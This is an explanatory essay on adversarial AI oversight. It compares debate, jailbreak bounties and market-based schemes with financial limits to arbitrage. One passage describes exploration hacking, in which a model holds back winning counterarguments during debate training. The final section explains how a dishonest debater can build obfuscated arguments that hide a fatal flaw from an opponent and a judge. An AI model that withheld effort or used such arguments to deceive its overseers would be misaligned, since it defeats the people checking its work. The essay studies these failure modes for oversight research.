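# When Exposing Errors Does Not Pay in Adversarial AI Oversight

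## How debate, bounties and markets rely on someone to expose errors

Adversarial AI oversight methods check an AI system's work by rewarding another party for finding errors in it. That party may be a second AI system arguing against the first, a researcher hunting for failures, or a trader betting that an answer is wrong. These methods are part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) frames the problem as one of resources, because an overseer with much less capacity than the system must reliably evaluate and steer it, even without being able to reproduce its reasoning.

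Some AI output is too hard for a person to judge. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI agent that carries out a social science research project. The agent might calculate hundreds of statistics for different subpopulations and then write up the most surprising one. A reader of the paper would see that result but not the discarded ones. Other output is easy enough to judge, but there is too much of it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human reviewers long before the work exceeds what experts can understand. They also know of no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.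 Bounties are in commercial use, but as far as the public record shows, debate and market-based oversight exist only in theory and experiments.

### The three schemes

Debate, bounties and markets all involve the same three roles. The claimant is the AI system or person whose answer, argument or product is being examined. The corrector's job is to expose an error in it, and the judge decides whether the alleged error is real. Settlement is when the dispute ends and the reward is transferred.

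*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the best-known scheme. Two AI systems receive a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each debater to maximise its chance of winning. Each debater is the claimant for its own answer and the corrector of its opponent's. The reward is winning, and it is settled when the judge gives the verdict. The debates take place during training, after which the system can answer questions without them.

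Debate is appealing because it can stay short even when the full case is enormous, since it follows only the line of argument where the two sides disagree. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Alice states how many primes lie below some large number, a total the judge could never check by counting. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent Bob points to that half. They then repeat the process on the half he chose. About twenty halvings reduce a range of a million numbers to a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

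A judge limited to polynomial time who only checks answers can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can handle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which theorists believe is much larger. Irving and colleagues get this result by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half contains the error, and this assumption lets him find out. He can't do so when the argument is obfuscated, meaning that both sides know it contains an error but neither can find it.

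Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels, while the two debaters saw the whole image. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, taking turns to reveal pixels. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest side won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if the liar could change its claim during the game. The experimenters assigned the roles, and neither side could misreport a pixel, so the result is evidence about whether an honest corrector can win, but not about whether training would produce one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) still describes it as unclear whether debate and similar proposals work for research tasks that are hard to grade clearly.

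A red-team bounty is a payment offered to anyone who demonstrates a specified failure of an AI system. The corrector is an outside researcher, and the usual target is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that would make the model answer all five biological safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and made the programme ongoing and private, with members applying to join and signing a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI may pay smaller sums for partial successes at its discretion. It is thus the claimant, judge and payer, and settlement comes when it accepts a submission and pays. Other programmes offer larger sums. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the company's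 separate programme for security flaws, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a contest with $300,000 in prize money for ways to jailbreak leading models.

Market-based oversight rewards AI systems or people for moving a price, or a buyer's decision, towards the truth. In a prediction market, the price is a probability, the corrector is a trader who thinks that probability is wrong, and the event usually serves as the judge. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard payment rule, under which a trader who changes the market's probability receives a constant times ln(new probability / old probability), where both probabilities are those of the actual outcome. If the constant is 100 and a trader moves an event's probability from 0.4 to 0.6, the trader gains about 41 if the event happens and loses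 about 41 if it does not. The market settles once the outcome is known or, in the design the paper adds for questions that no event will ever answer, once a set number of pieces of evidence have accumulated.

Other versions replace the event with a person's considered opinion. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes that one model predict what a human will conclude and another earn its reward by shifting that prediction. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version in which one copy of a language model gave a probability and another copy argued to move it as far as possible. Each exchange ended after ten judgments, or sooner if the last three were within 0.2 of one another. Average accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points for the Qwen3 models, depending on the test, while the GPT models gained less than 3 points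 on any test and lost a point on one. Gho and colleagues assumed good faith on both sides and prompted the second copy to argue, so the gains are evidence of what a corrector can contribute when it takes part, but little evidence about whether a reward would lead it to do so.

### The shared assumption

All three schemes assume that where there is an error, someone gains by exposing it. Irving and colleagues base debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this is true in any given setting is an empirical question. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) build on a related idea with the agent score difference, which measures how much a scheme favours truth-telling over deception.

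However, refuting a lie can be easier than telling it and still not be profitable. It may take a tenth of the effort and still cost the refuter more than they will ever receive. Debate closes part of this gap by design, since the opponent wins whatever the exposed liar loses. In a bounty program, the company sets the reward, which need not reflect the work involved or the harm the flaw could do. Economists have studied a similar gap in financial markets, where the costs and risks that stop informed traders from correcting a wrong price are called limits to arbitrage.

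### When a corrector acts

A small calculation makes the assumption easier to test. Suppose a corrector has a possible objection. Pursuing it costs c, in money, time or computation. If the judge upholds the objection, the corrector receives R; if the judge rejects it, the corrector loses L, which might be a deposit, a losing bet or some reputation. Write p for the chance that the judge upholds it. For a corrector who cares only about the average result and could otherwise do nothing, acting pays if

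pR − (1 − p)L − c > 0.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(R + L) > c + L, and therefore

p > (c + L) / (R + L).

With R = 100, L = 50 and c = 20, the threshold is 70/150, or about 0.47. A corrector with a 40% chance of success stays silent, although the prize is five times the cost of trying.

Delay raises the threshold, because money that arrives in a year is worth less than money today and the corrector cannot use the same effort or capital elsewhere while waiting. Let d be the fraction of the reward's value that survives the wait. If the corrector bears the cost and any loss early but collects the reward late, R becomes dR and the threshold becomes (c + L)/(dR + L). It rises from 0.47 to 0.54 at d = 0.8, and to 0.70 at d = 0.5. Once the delayed reward is worth no more than c, even a certain win is not worth pursuing. If the loss also falls due only at settlement, as it does for many traders,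 the threshold still rises because the corrector spends c today, but only to 0.50 at d = 0.8.

| Change from the starting case | R | L | c | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 20 | 0.47 |
| Rejection costs nothing | 100 | 0 | 20 | 0.20 |
| The flaw costs three times as much to find and prove | 100 | 50 | 60 | 0.73 |
| Rejection costs four times as much | 100 | 200 | 20 | 0.73 |
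| The reward loses half its value before settlement | 50 | 50 | 20 | 0.70 |

Correction can therefore fail because it is too costly, too risky or too slow. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which cost alone prevents correction. A buyer must choose between two options, worth 1 and 0. A cheap piece of information points to the better option, an equally cheap rebuttal points back to the worse one, and the answer to the rebuttal costs 100. Nobody will pay 100 to correct a decision worth 1. The holder of the original information foresees this and never offers it, so the buyer chooses the worse option.

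Risk enters through both L and p. p is the chance that the judge upholds the objection, which can differ a good deal from the chance that the objection is right. Suppose a corrector is certain of a flaw but the judge recognises real flaws only 40% of the time. Then p is 0.4, below the threshold of 0.47, and the corrector does not report the flaw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) shows how much the judge's habits can matter. In the experiment, a language model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's rulings in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking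 it. These two weaknesses appeared together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, and Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are few.

Scheme designers cannot solve the problem of risk just by abolishing the penalty L, because it keeps out dishonest correctors as well as deterring honest ones with uncertain cases. If a judge wrongly upholds a quarter of baseless objections, a baseless objection has a p of 0.25. With L at 50, the threshold is 0.47, so filing one does not pay. With L at zero, the threshold drops to 0.20 and filing baseless objections becomes profitable.

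The reporting threshold also depends on when the corrector bears the cost. The formula treats finding a flaw and reporting it as a single decision, but the search comes first. If 15 of the 20 went on the search, a corrector who has already found a flaw needs to recover only the remaining 5, and the threshold for reporting falls to 55/150, or 0.37. Someone who counts reports can therefore conclude that a scheme is working while many flaws stay hidden because nobody thought them worth looking for. Slow correction can also do harm even if the corrector is eventually paid in full, because people may have long since acted on the error.

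### Correctors who can stay out, and debaters who cannot

The condition compares acting with doing nothing, so it applies to people and systems that are free to do nothing. A bounty hunter can work on something else. In Hossain and colleagues' design, traders may submit a belief, a piece of evidence, both or neither. When acting is worse for such correctors than doing nothing, they leave, and the scheme's operator may find it hard to tell whether they have left or there are no errors to expose.

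A debater in training cannot walk away, and in a zero-sum game it usually loses if it does not challenge a wrong answer. It must choose between a certain loss of L and a gamble on the objection, so it should object whenever pR − (1 − p)L − c > −L, which simplifies to p > c/(R + L). With the same figures as before, the threshold is 20/150, or about 0.13, compared with 0.47 for a corrector who could walk away. This is an advantage of debate over bounties and markets, because the risk of rejection is no longer a reason to stay silent. But it also encourages weak or misleading objections, since a debater that is losing anyway has little reason to hold them back.

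A compelled debater searches for flaws using a fixed amount of computation set by its designers, rather than at its own expense. If finding the flaw takes more computation than that, the debater argues without it and forfeits the reward. An expense that would deter a bounty hunter from searching therefore corresponds to a low p in debate. Theoretical work accordingly measures effort in computing steps and in questions put to the human judge. Li and colleagues, for example, count how many questions any protocol needs to reliably locate a flawed step.

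The voluntary condition can apply to a model in training as well as to people. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also describe a training scheme in which copies of a model add information in turn, and a copy can add nothing and score zero if its expected score from contributing is negative. The critic used by Elasky and colleagues falls between the two kinds of corrector. It has to take a position, but it may agree with the proposed answer, and both sides can win.

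Requiring a model to debate also does not guarantee that it will debate well. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists as a limitation of simple debate the assumption that both sides will faithfully engage as adversaries. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which two debaters learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies because there are none left to point out, and then lose to the first debater that starts lying again. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues consider a more deliberate failure called exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain winning replies so that training will not reinforce them. It might hold back a good counterargument that it does not want people to know about. Such a debater may leave an error unexposed even when R is large and c is close to zero. Buhl and colleagues would require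 evidence that a model is not passing up reward in this way before anyone relied on debate training, and they wrote that they did not yet know how to obtain it.

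## Why known mispricings persist in financial markets

On 2 March 2000, 3Com, a US maker of computer networking equipment, sold about 5% of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld computers, to the public. 3Com kept the other 95% and announced that, if the tax authorities approved, it would give those shares to its own shareholders before the end of the year. They would receive about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share they owned. Palm closed that day at $95.06, so 1.525 Palm shares were worth about $145. A 3Com share should have been worth at least that much, even before counting 3Com's profitable main business, but it closed at $81.81.

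Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, calculated that these prices implied a value of −$63 a share, or about −$22 billion in total, for everything 3Com owned apart from Palm. Shares can't be worth less than nothing, and 3Com held more than $10 a share in cash and securities, so this value made no sense. The Wall Street Journal ran two articles on the discrepancy the next day and the New York Times ran one, but the implied value stayed negative for 47 trading days. Lamont and Thaler found clear cases of the same anomaly in six of the 18 similar share sales they examined from 1996 to 2000.

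The obvious way to profit was to buy 3Com shares and sell Palm shares short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and later returning replacements to the lender. A trader who bought one 3Com share and sold 1.525 borrowed Palm shares would have immediately taken in $63 more than the 3Com share cost. The trader could then have repaid the loan with the Palm shares that 3Com later distributed, and would still have owned a stake in the rest of 3Com.

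But the trader first had to find someone willing to lend Palm shares. There is no central exchange for borrowing shares, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the brokers and institutions holding much of Palm's stock had generally agreed not to lend it to short sellers straight after the sale. Lamont and Thaler note that some companies ask their shareholders not to lend, to keep short sellers from driving the price down. 3Com could not lend its own 95% because it had not registered those shares with the regulator.

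Once Palm shares became available to borrow, borrowing them was expensive. Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024) obtained a large broker's records for *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*. The broker's fees were about 25% a year in April and early May and about 50% after that, with a peak near 60%. At 60% a year, borrowing $145 worth of Palm shares from March until December would have cost about $65, slightly more than the entire gap.

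Cherkes and colleagues conclude that the prices were right. A publicly traded Palm share could earn its owner lending fees, while a Palm share held by 3Com could not, so the public share was worth more. They use options prices from 16 March to work out what traders would then have paid for a Palm share delivered in November, and from that figure they put the rest of 3Com at a positive $7.35 a share. There was also a real chance that 3Com would never hand out its Palm shares. In an earlier study of 84 similar cases, prices failed to converge in 30%. On 8 May, 3Com announced that it had tax approval and would hand out the shares in July. The next day, Palm fell almost 10% and 3Com rose more than 10%.

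Cherkes and colleagues acknowledge that this account does not explain why some investors owned Palm shares without lending them out, even though 3Com looked like a cheaper way to own the same thing. They suggest that these investors doubted 3Com would distribute its Palm shares. Lamont and Thaler call them irrational, for lack of a better word. Either way, a trader who noticed the price gap could not count on profiting from it. Lamont and Thaler conclude more generally that a price can be badly wrong even when traders cannot profit from it.

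### Why real arbitrage needs capital

Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing where it is expensive. Chicago Booth's *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, a short account of the Palm research, gives the example of an investor who buys an ounce of gold in London for $100 and sells it in New York for $150. Buying pushes the London price up and selling pushes the New York price down until the gap closes. In the textbook version, the trade needs no capital and carries no risk. If real trading worked that way, visible pricing errors would vanish almost at once.

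Shleifer and Vishny (1997) show in *The Limits of Arbitrage* how easily those conditions fail, even in a simple trade. Suppose a contract to deliver German government bonds costs 240,000 marks in London and an identical contract costs 245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys in London and sells in Frankfurt, but has to deposit 3,000 marks at one exchange and 3,500 at the other as security. If both prices then move to 242,500, the arbitrageur collects 2,500 marks from each exchange and recovers the deposits. But if the Frankfurt price first climbs to 250,000, that exchange immediately demands another 5,000 marks. An arbitrageur who can keep meeting such demands until the prices converge will profit, but one who cannot has to close the trade at a loss despite being right about the error.

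Shleifer and Vishny argue that most small traders lack the knowledge to spot mispricings. If millions of them could each take a tiny position, none would run out of money. Instead, the trades fall to a few specialists, who rely largely on money from banks, endowments and wealthy individuals who do not understand the trades. When a mispricing grows, these investors see only a loss. They may reasonably suspect that the specialist is incompetent and withdraw their money, even though the trade has become more attractive.

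### What happens when investors judge by past returns

Shleifer and Vishny's model of this problem has one asset, three periods and three groups. Noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's true value, are too pessimistic about it. Arbitrageurs know the true value, V. Their investors know neither V nor the trading strategy, and judge the arbitrageurs only by past returns. In period 3 the true value becomes known and the price equals V, so an arbitrageur who can hold the asset until then is certain to profit.

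The size of the noise traders' pessimism is S, and together they spend V − S on the asset. The arbitrageurs start with funds of F₁ and invest D₁ of them. There is one unit of the asset, so its price equals the total amount that the two groups spend on it:

p₁ = V − S₁ + D₁

In period 2, pessimism deepens from S₁ to S₂ with probability q. Otherwise it disappears and the price returns to V. If it deepens, the arbitrageurs invest all the funds they have left, F₂, because the price is certain to recover in the next period:

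p₂ = V − S₂ + F₂

How much they have left depends on their investors, who follow this funding rule:

F₂ = a(D₁p₂/p₁ + F₁ − D₁) + (1 − a)F₁

The first bracket is the current value of the arbitrageurs' original funds, including any cash they held back. The number a measures how strongly investors react to results. If a is 1, the arbitrageurs keep whatever remains after their losses. If a is above 1, investors also withdraw money after a loss and add money after a gain. If the arbitrageurs invested everything at the start, D₁ equals F₁ and the rule simplifies to F₂ = F₁[1 − a(1 − p₂/p₁)].

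Shleifer and Vishny work through an example with V = 1, F₁ = 0.2, a = 1.2, S₁ = 0.3 and S₂ = 0.4. If the arbitrageurs invest everything, the first price is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.90. If pessimism then deepens, the price and the funds drag each other down, since a lower price costs the arbitrageurs money and having less money to invest lowers the price. Putting the funding rule into the second price equation gives

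p₂ = 0.6 + 0.2[1 − 1.2(1 − p₂/0.9)],

and therefore p₂ = 0.7636. Funds fall from 0.20 to 0.1636. The pricing error has grown from 0.10 to 0.24, and the return from holding the asset until period 3 has risen from 11% to 31%. Yet the arbitrageurs hold less of the asset than before, 0.214 units instead of 0.222. Correctors withdraw when the error is largest.

Recalculating the example with other values of a shows how much of this is due to the investors. The table assumes that the arbitrageurs still invest everything at the start, when they hold 0.222 units.

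| Investors' reaction to a loss | a | Funds in period 2 | Price in period 2 | Units held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all lost money | 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.250 |
| Neither add nor withdraw money | 1 | 0.171 | 0.771 | 0.222 |
| Withdraw a little (the original example) | 1.2 | 0.164 | 0.764 | 0.214 |
| Withdraw as much again as the loss | 2 | 0.120 | 0.720 | 0.167 |
| Withdraw twice the loss | 3 | 0 | 0.600 | 0 |

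Arbitrageurs with secure funding would buy more as the price fell. In the original example, the price ends 0.036 lower than it would with secure funding. About four-fifths of that gap arises because the arbitrageurs cannot replace the money they lost, and only the rest comes from withdrawals. The withdrawals do, however, make the arbitrageurs sell rather than hold.

Arbitrageurs who fear that a mispricing will deepen may also hold back cash before it does. In the example, they invest everything only if q, the probability that pessimism deepens, is below 0.35. If q is 0.5, they invest 0.174 and keep the rest as cash, so the first price is 0.874 instead of 0.90. If pessimism then deepens, they have 0.177 to invest and the price is 0.777, slightly higher than if they had invested everything at first. In this case they buy more of the asset as it gets cheaper. They sell as the price falls only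 if q is below about 0.39, which Shleifer and Vishny describe as extreme circumstances, in which the initial error looked so attractive that arbitrageurs kept little or nothing in reserve.

Shleifer and Vishny do not conclude that prices are generally less accurate when investors react more strongly to results. If a price recovers gradually, early gains bring in more money and speed up the rest of the recovery. When a price moves only moderately, withdrawals may come too slowly to matter. Traders with independent money may also step in, but Shleifer and Vishny argue that by the time an error is very large, most people who understand that market have already committed their money. They cite US bank shares in 1990–91, when many funds that specialised in cheap shares bought heavily as prices fell, lost most of the money they managed, and had to sell before the recovery.

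When the earlier threshold for acting, p > (c + L)/(R + L), is applied to arbitrage, p must be the probability that the arbitrageur still holds the asset when its price reaches V. Even an arbitrageur who is certain that the price will reach V can rationally ignore the mispricing if it will take a year to correct and they only have enough money to hold the position for three months.

### Four kinds of cost

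Arbitrageurs face other obstacles besides running out of investors' money. *Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010) surveys the theory and sorts the main costs into four classes: risk, short-selling costs, limits on borrowing, and limits on equity (the money that investors put into a fund). It fits all four into a simple model with two related assets. Outside investors suddenly want to buy u shares of one asset, and arbitrageurs sell them those shares while buying the other asset as a hedge.

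When risk is the only cost, the price of the asset in demand rises above its expected payoff by

(arbitrageurs' risk aversion) × (variance of the payoff) × (1 − ρ²) × u,

where ρ is the correlation between the two assets' payoffs. With a correlation of 0.9, hedging removes 81% of the error that would otherwise remain. A perfect substitute removes all of it. Errors therefore last longest in assets that resemble nothing else, because nobody can bet against them without also betting on everything else that affects their value.

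Besides uncertainty about the payoff, arbitrageurs face noise trader risk, the risk that a wrong price gets more wrong before it is corrected. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann named it in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1990), and it is what harms the arbitrageurs in Shleifer and Vishny's model. In the original argument, as Gromb and Vayanos describe it, an asset pays exactly the rate of interest for ever, so one dollar's worth should always cost one dollar. If every arbitrageur has to sell after one period, each of them cares about what the next buyers will pay. If the arbitrageurs expect the price to fluctuate, they will not trade enough to hold it steady, and so it does fluctuate.

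That result is fragile. It requires an infinite horizon as well as impatient arbitrageurs, and Gromb and Vayanos report that it disappeared when Loewenstein and Willard (2006) ruled out negative prices or imposed borrowing limits. Gromb and Vayanos accept this criticism of the extreme case but maintain the broader point that unpredictable demand deters anyone who may have to sell early.

If borrowing a share to sell it short costs c, arbitrageurs do so only when the price is at least c too high, so even two identical assets can differ in price by c. Gromb and Vayanos apply this to Palm, with c as the fee for borrowing its shares.

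Limits on borrowing matter even when the two assets are identical and the trade carries no risk if held to the end. Lenders want protection on each side of the trade against the largest possible price move, which Gromb and Vayanos call ε. If outside investors want u shares, arbitrageurs can close the gap completely only if their wealth is at least 2uε. For example, if outside investors want 100 shares and each asset's payoff could differ from its average by up to $5, arbitrageurs need $1,000 to close the gap. With less, part of the error can survive even though everyone involved knows about it. Falling prices can also reduce the arbitrageurs' wealth and force them to sell, which makes the error worse. Shleifer and Vishny showed that limits on equity have a similar effect through withdrawals.

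Gromb and Vayanos do not claim that their list is complete. It leaves out synchronisation risk, which is a trader's uncertainty about when others will act. They also assume that arbitrageurs already know an asset's true value. In practice arbitrageurs have to pay to learn it, which leads to Grossman and Stiglitz's paradox that nobody would pay for research if prices already reflected its results.

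### Can arbitrageurs protect themselves?

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, arbitrageurs have to accept whatever funding rule their investors follow. Hombert and Thesmar (2014), in *Overcoming limits of arbitrage*, point out that real funds can negotiate these terms. A hedge fund may impose a lockup, a period during which new investors cannot withdraw their money, or allow withdrawals only on certain dates after advance notice. In their version of the model, a fund can get investors to accept such restrictions by charging lower fees.

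They tested the idea on 4,426 annual observations of hedge funds from 1994 to 2007, comparing funds whose notice and withdrawal periods added up to at least three months with funds that let investors withdraw sooner. After a year in which a fund earned less than US Treasury bills, withdrawals took 13.4% of assets from the funds with shorter periods and 9.6% from those with longer periods. The funds with longer periods then returned 5.3 percentage points more the following year. After a good year, the two groups did not differ significantly, as the model predicts, since a fund that has just made money is not at risk of withdrawals.

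This is good evidence that some funds protect themselves, but it does not show how much the protection achieves. In Hombert and Thesmar's model, funds buy more protection when they trade in assets whose prices can fall further below their true value, and those assets also rebound more strongly. Part of the 5.3 points may therefore reflect the assets these funds chose. When Hombert and Thesmar compared funds by lockups alone and controlled for differences in strategy, the gap shrank to 2.5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

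Only 22% of the observations came from funds with a lockup, and the average dollar under management was secure from withdrawal for just three months. Shleifer and Vishny had suggested that investors may avoid lockups because the terms that let a good manager survive a run of losses could also leave them stuck with a bad one.

### Do the limits matter as much as the theory suggests?

Some economists think the limits on arbitrage do less harm than these models suggest. Gromb and Vayanos (2017), in *The Dynamics of Financially Constrained Arbitrage*, model a market over many periods and find that a shortage of arbitrage money tends to correct itself. When arbitrageurs lose money, mispricings grow and the return from correcting them rises, so the arbitrageurs' remaining money grows faster until it returns to its normal level. Shleifer and Vishny's model, with only three periods, is too short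 to show this recovery. However, the recovery is gradual, so anyone who has to rely on the price in the meantime is still exposed to the error.

Brav, Heaton and Li (2010), in *The Limits of the Limits of Arbitrage*, tested whether well-known anomalies are stronger among shares with more unpredictable returns, as they should be if risk keeps arbitrageurs away. They found strong support for this among overpriced shares but none among underpriced ones. The second result is a problem for Shleifer and Vishny, who predicted that unpredictable returns would deter arbitrage and modelled an underpriced asset. The results fit better with the view that short selling is the main obstacle, since arbitrageurs need to sell short to correct overpricing but not underpricing.

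An experiment by US regulators supports the same conclusion. They relaxed short-selling restrictions for a nearly random set of shares, and *The Causal Effect of Limits to Arbitrage on Asset Pricing Anomalies* (Chu, Hirshleifer and Ma, 2020) found that 11 known anomalies became weaker among those shares. Because the shares were chosen almost at random, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than comparisons between funds or companies that chose their own arrangements.

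Traders who have little capital and face severe short-selling restrictions may still be able to profit from correcting an overvalued stock. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* describes small traders who do this by spending heavily to identify overvalued companies and then revealing their findings in a credible way. Other people then do most of the correcting, so these traders don't have to keep betting against the error until the price comes right, as they would if they kept the finding secret.

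### Which costs carry over to AI oversight

Debate and bounties are more like this last strategy than like Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrage, because the corrector wins by showing a flaw to a judge and does not have to hold a position while others remain mistaken. Capital therefore matters less and proof matters more. But in Shleifer and Vishny's model the asset's true value becomes known in period 3 whatever anyone does, whereas a debate ends with a verdict that may be wrong and may never be corrected.

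The comparison with arbitrageurs is weakest for a debater in self-play, where one model argues both sides during training. The debater has no investors, does not borrow and cannot leave. Training is the closest equivalent to the funding rule, because a critic trained on its win rate will learn to drop true objections that the judge keeps rejecting. This weakens the critic but does not remove it from the debate, the way a loss of funding removes an arbitrageur from the market.

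Bounty hunters and human traders are closer to arbitrageurs, because they can leave and may depend on a backer who sees only results. A security firm might reassign a team that has gone six months without a payout, even if the team is close to finding a serious flaw. A salary or fixed grant would protect the team much as a lockup protects a fund from early withdrawals, but both protect poor searchers as well as good ones. A company that decides who may test its model can also keep critics out, much as a company can ask its shareholders not to lend their shares to short sellers.

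Noise trader risk depends on how a market pays traders. Under the payment rule that Hossain and colleagues start from, a trader's gain or loss depends only on their own trade and the final outcome, regardless of how the price moves in between. The trader is therefore never asked to deposit more money. The risk returns if the trader has to sell early, or if a backer sees the current price and loses confidence.

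| Cost in finance | Nearest counterpart in AI oversight | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the asset's true value | Uncertainty about whether a suspected flaw is real | Close in all three schemes |
| Noise trader risk | A market's probability moves further from the truth before settlement | Close if traders may have to leave early; fails in a debate with a single verdict |
| Short-selling costs and refusals to lend | Fees, applications and access rules that keep critics out | Close for bounties and some markets; fails in debate, where the designers assign an opponent |
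| Limits on borrowing | Deposits that a corrector must pay before objecting | Partial where a scheme requires deposits; fails in self-play, where the debater borrows nothing |
| Withdrawals by investors after losses | An employer or funder gives up on a team that has won nothing lately | Close for people with backers; fails in self-play, where there are no investors |
| Abandoning a trade before the price recovers | A bounty hunter or trader stops work before proving the flaw | Close for volunteers; fails in self-play, where the debater cannot leave |

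## Finding the flaw in an argument built to hide it

A debater in self-play needs no capital, but it still has to find a flaw before it can show the judge. Irving and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that debaters had unlimited computing power. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported that in trials with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the opponent could not locate.

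The debaters argued over physics problems, such as what happens to the water level when icebergs with various things inside them melt. They knew more physics than the judges, whom Barnes and Christiano recruited online. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

Barnes and Christiano could fix many of the early failures by changing the rules, but these changes did not stop obfuscated arguments. When dishonest debaters dodged criticism, the researchers made each side set out separate claims, and each round then examined one disputed claim from the round before. Another debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one place and the ice plus its air bubble in another. The remedy for AI debates is to save a copy of each debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what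 the statement meant. In the human trials, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could stand in for the copy.

### How to build an obfuscated argument

To defend its answer, the dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The claim must be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends each of these statements in the same way.

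Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic. Let F be the false answer and A a statement with a 50% chance of being true. The dishonest debater asserts:

(1) A

(2) A implies F

Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, (2) is false, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. If A is false, (1) is false, while (2) counts as true because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. To defend (1), the debater picks another statement, B, that is also 50% likely to be true, and asserts:

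(1.1) B implies A

(1.2) (B implies A) implies A

A third statement, C, splits (2) in the same way. Exactly one of the four resulting statements is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Every further round doubles the number of statements without adding another false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024, and an opponent who picks one at random will pick a true one 99.9% of the time. The dishonest debater has to write only 20 statements for those ten rounds, because a debate follows a single branch.

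### Why the judge cannot tell the difference

An honest debater may also need a long argument that a single error would ruin. Its dishonest opponent can then say that there must be a mistake somewhere, even though it can't say where. The judge hears much the same exchange whether the long argument is honest or dishonest. One debater says the argument is probably sound, the other says it probably isn't, and the steps the judge checks are correct, except that a step in the dishonest argument will very occasionally be wrong.

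Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs that an argument is dishonest. An obfuscated argument does not reflect how the debater reached its belief, but an honest argument may not either, because an expert often relies on intuition and has to construct a separate, longer case for a layperson. Honest arguments can also be long, so length is not a reliable sign. When Barnes and Christiano mapped two honest physics arguments as trees of claims and supporting claims, each had about 30 nodes with less than half of the tree filled in. The two sides' probabilities for the claims at the ends of the branches, which the judge was supposed to settle directly, differed by at most four percentage points, roughly 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

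Even if a judge is 99% sure of each step in a long argument, the argument may well contain an error. With 30 independent steps, there is a 26% chance that at least one is wrong. With 60, the chance is 45%.

### The RSA-2048 example

RSA-2048 is a very large number, the product of two primes that are extremely hard to find. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says it does. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so the honest debater runs one and supplies a proof that the test is reliable. The proof has two parts, one showing that a lemma is true and the other showing that the lemma implies the test works.

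The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no prime factors, picks a number X, and makes two claims:

(1) No prime below X divides RSA-2048.

(2) No prime above X divides it either.

The example works only if both claims are limited to numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048, where exactly one of its two prime factors lies. Without that limit, the honest debater would always know which claim was false, because one factor is below the square root and the other is above it. With the limit and a well-chosen X, the honest debater knows that one claim is false but not which one. If it could always tell, it could factor RSA-2048 in about a thousand steps by repeatedly halving the range.

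The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that either the lemma or the implication must be wrong but that it does not know which. Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would defeat debate. A judge could learn that mistakes in such a proof are much easier to find than the factors of a huge number, so failing to find a mistake is better evidence that there is none. One reader asked why the judge could not check the whole honest proof. Barnes told Filan in a 2021 podcast interview that the proof would not be very long. The physics arguments worried her and Christiano more because the honest and dishonest versions had no such obvious difference.

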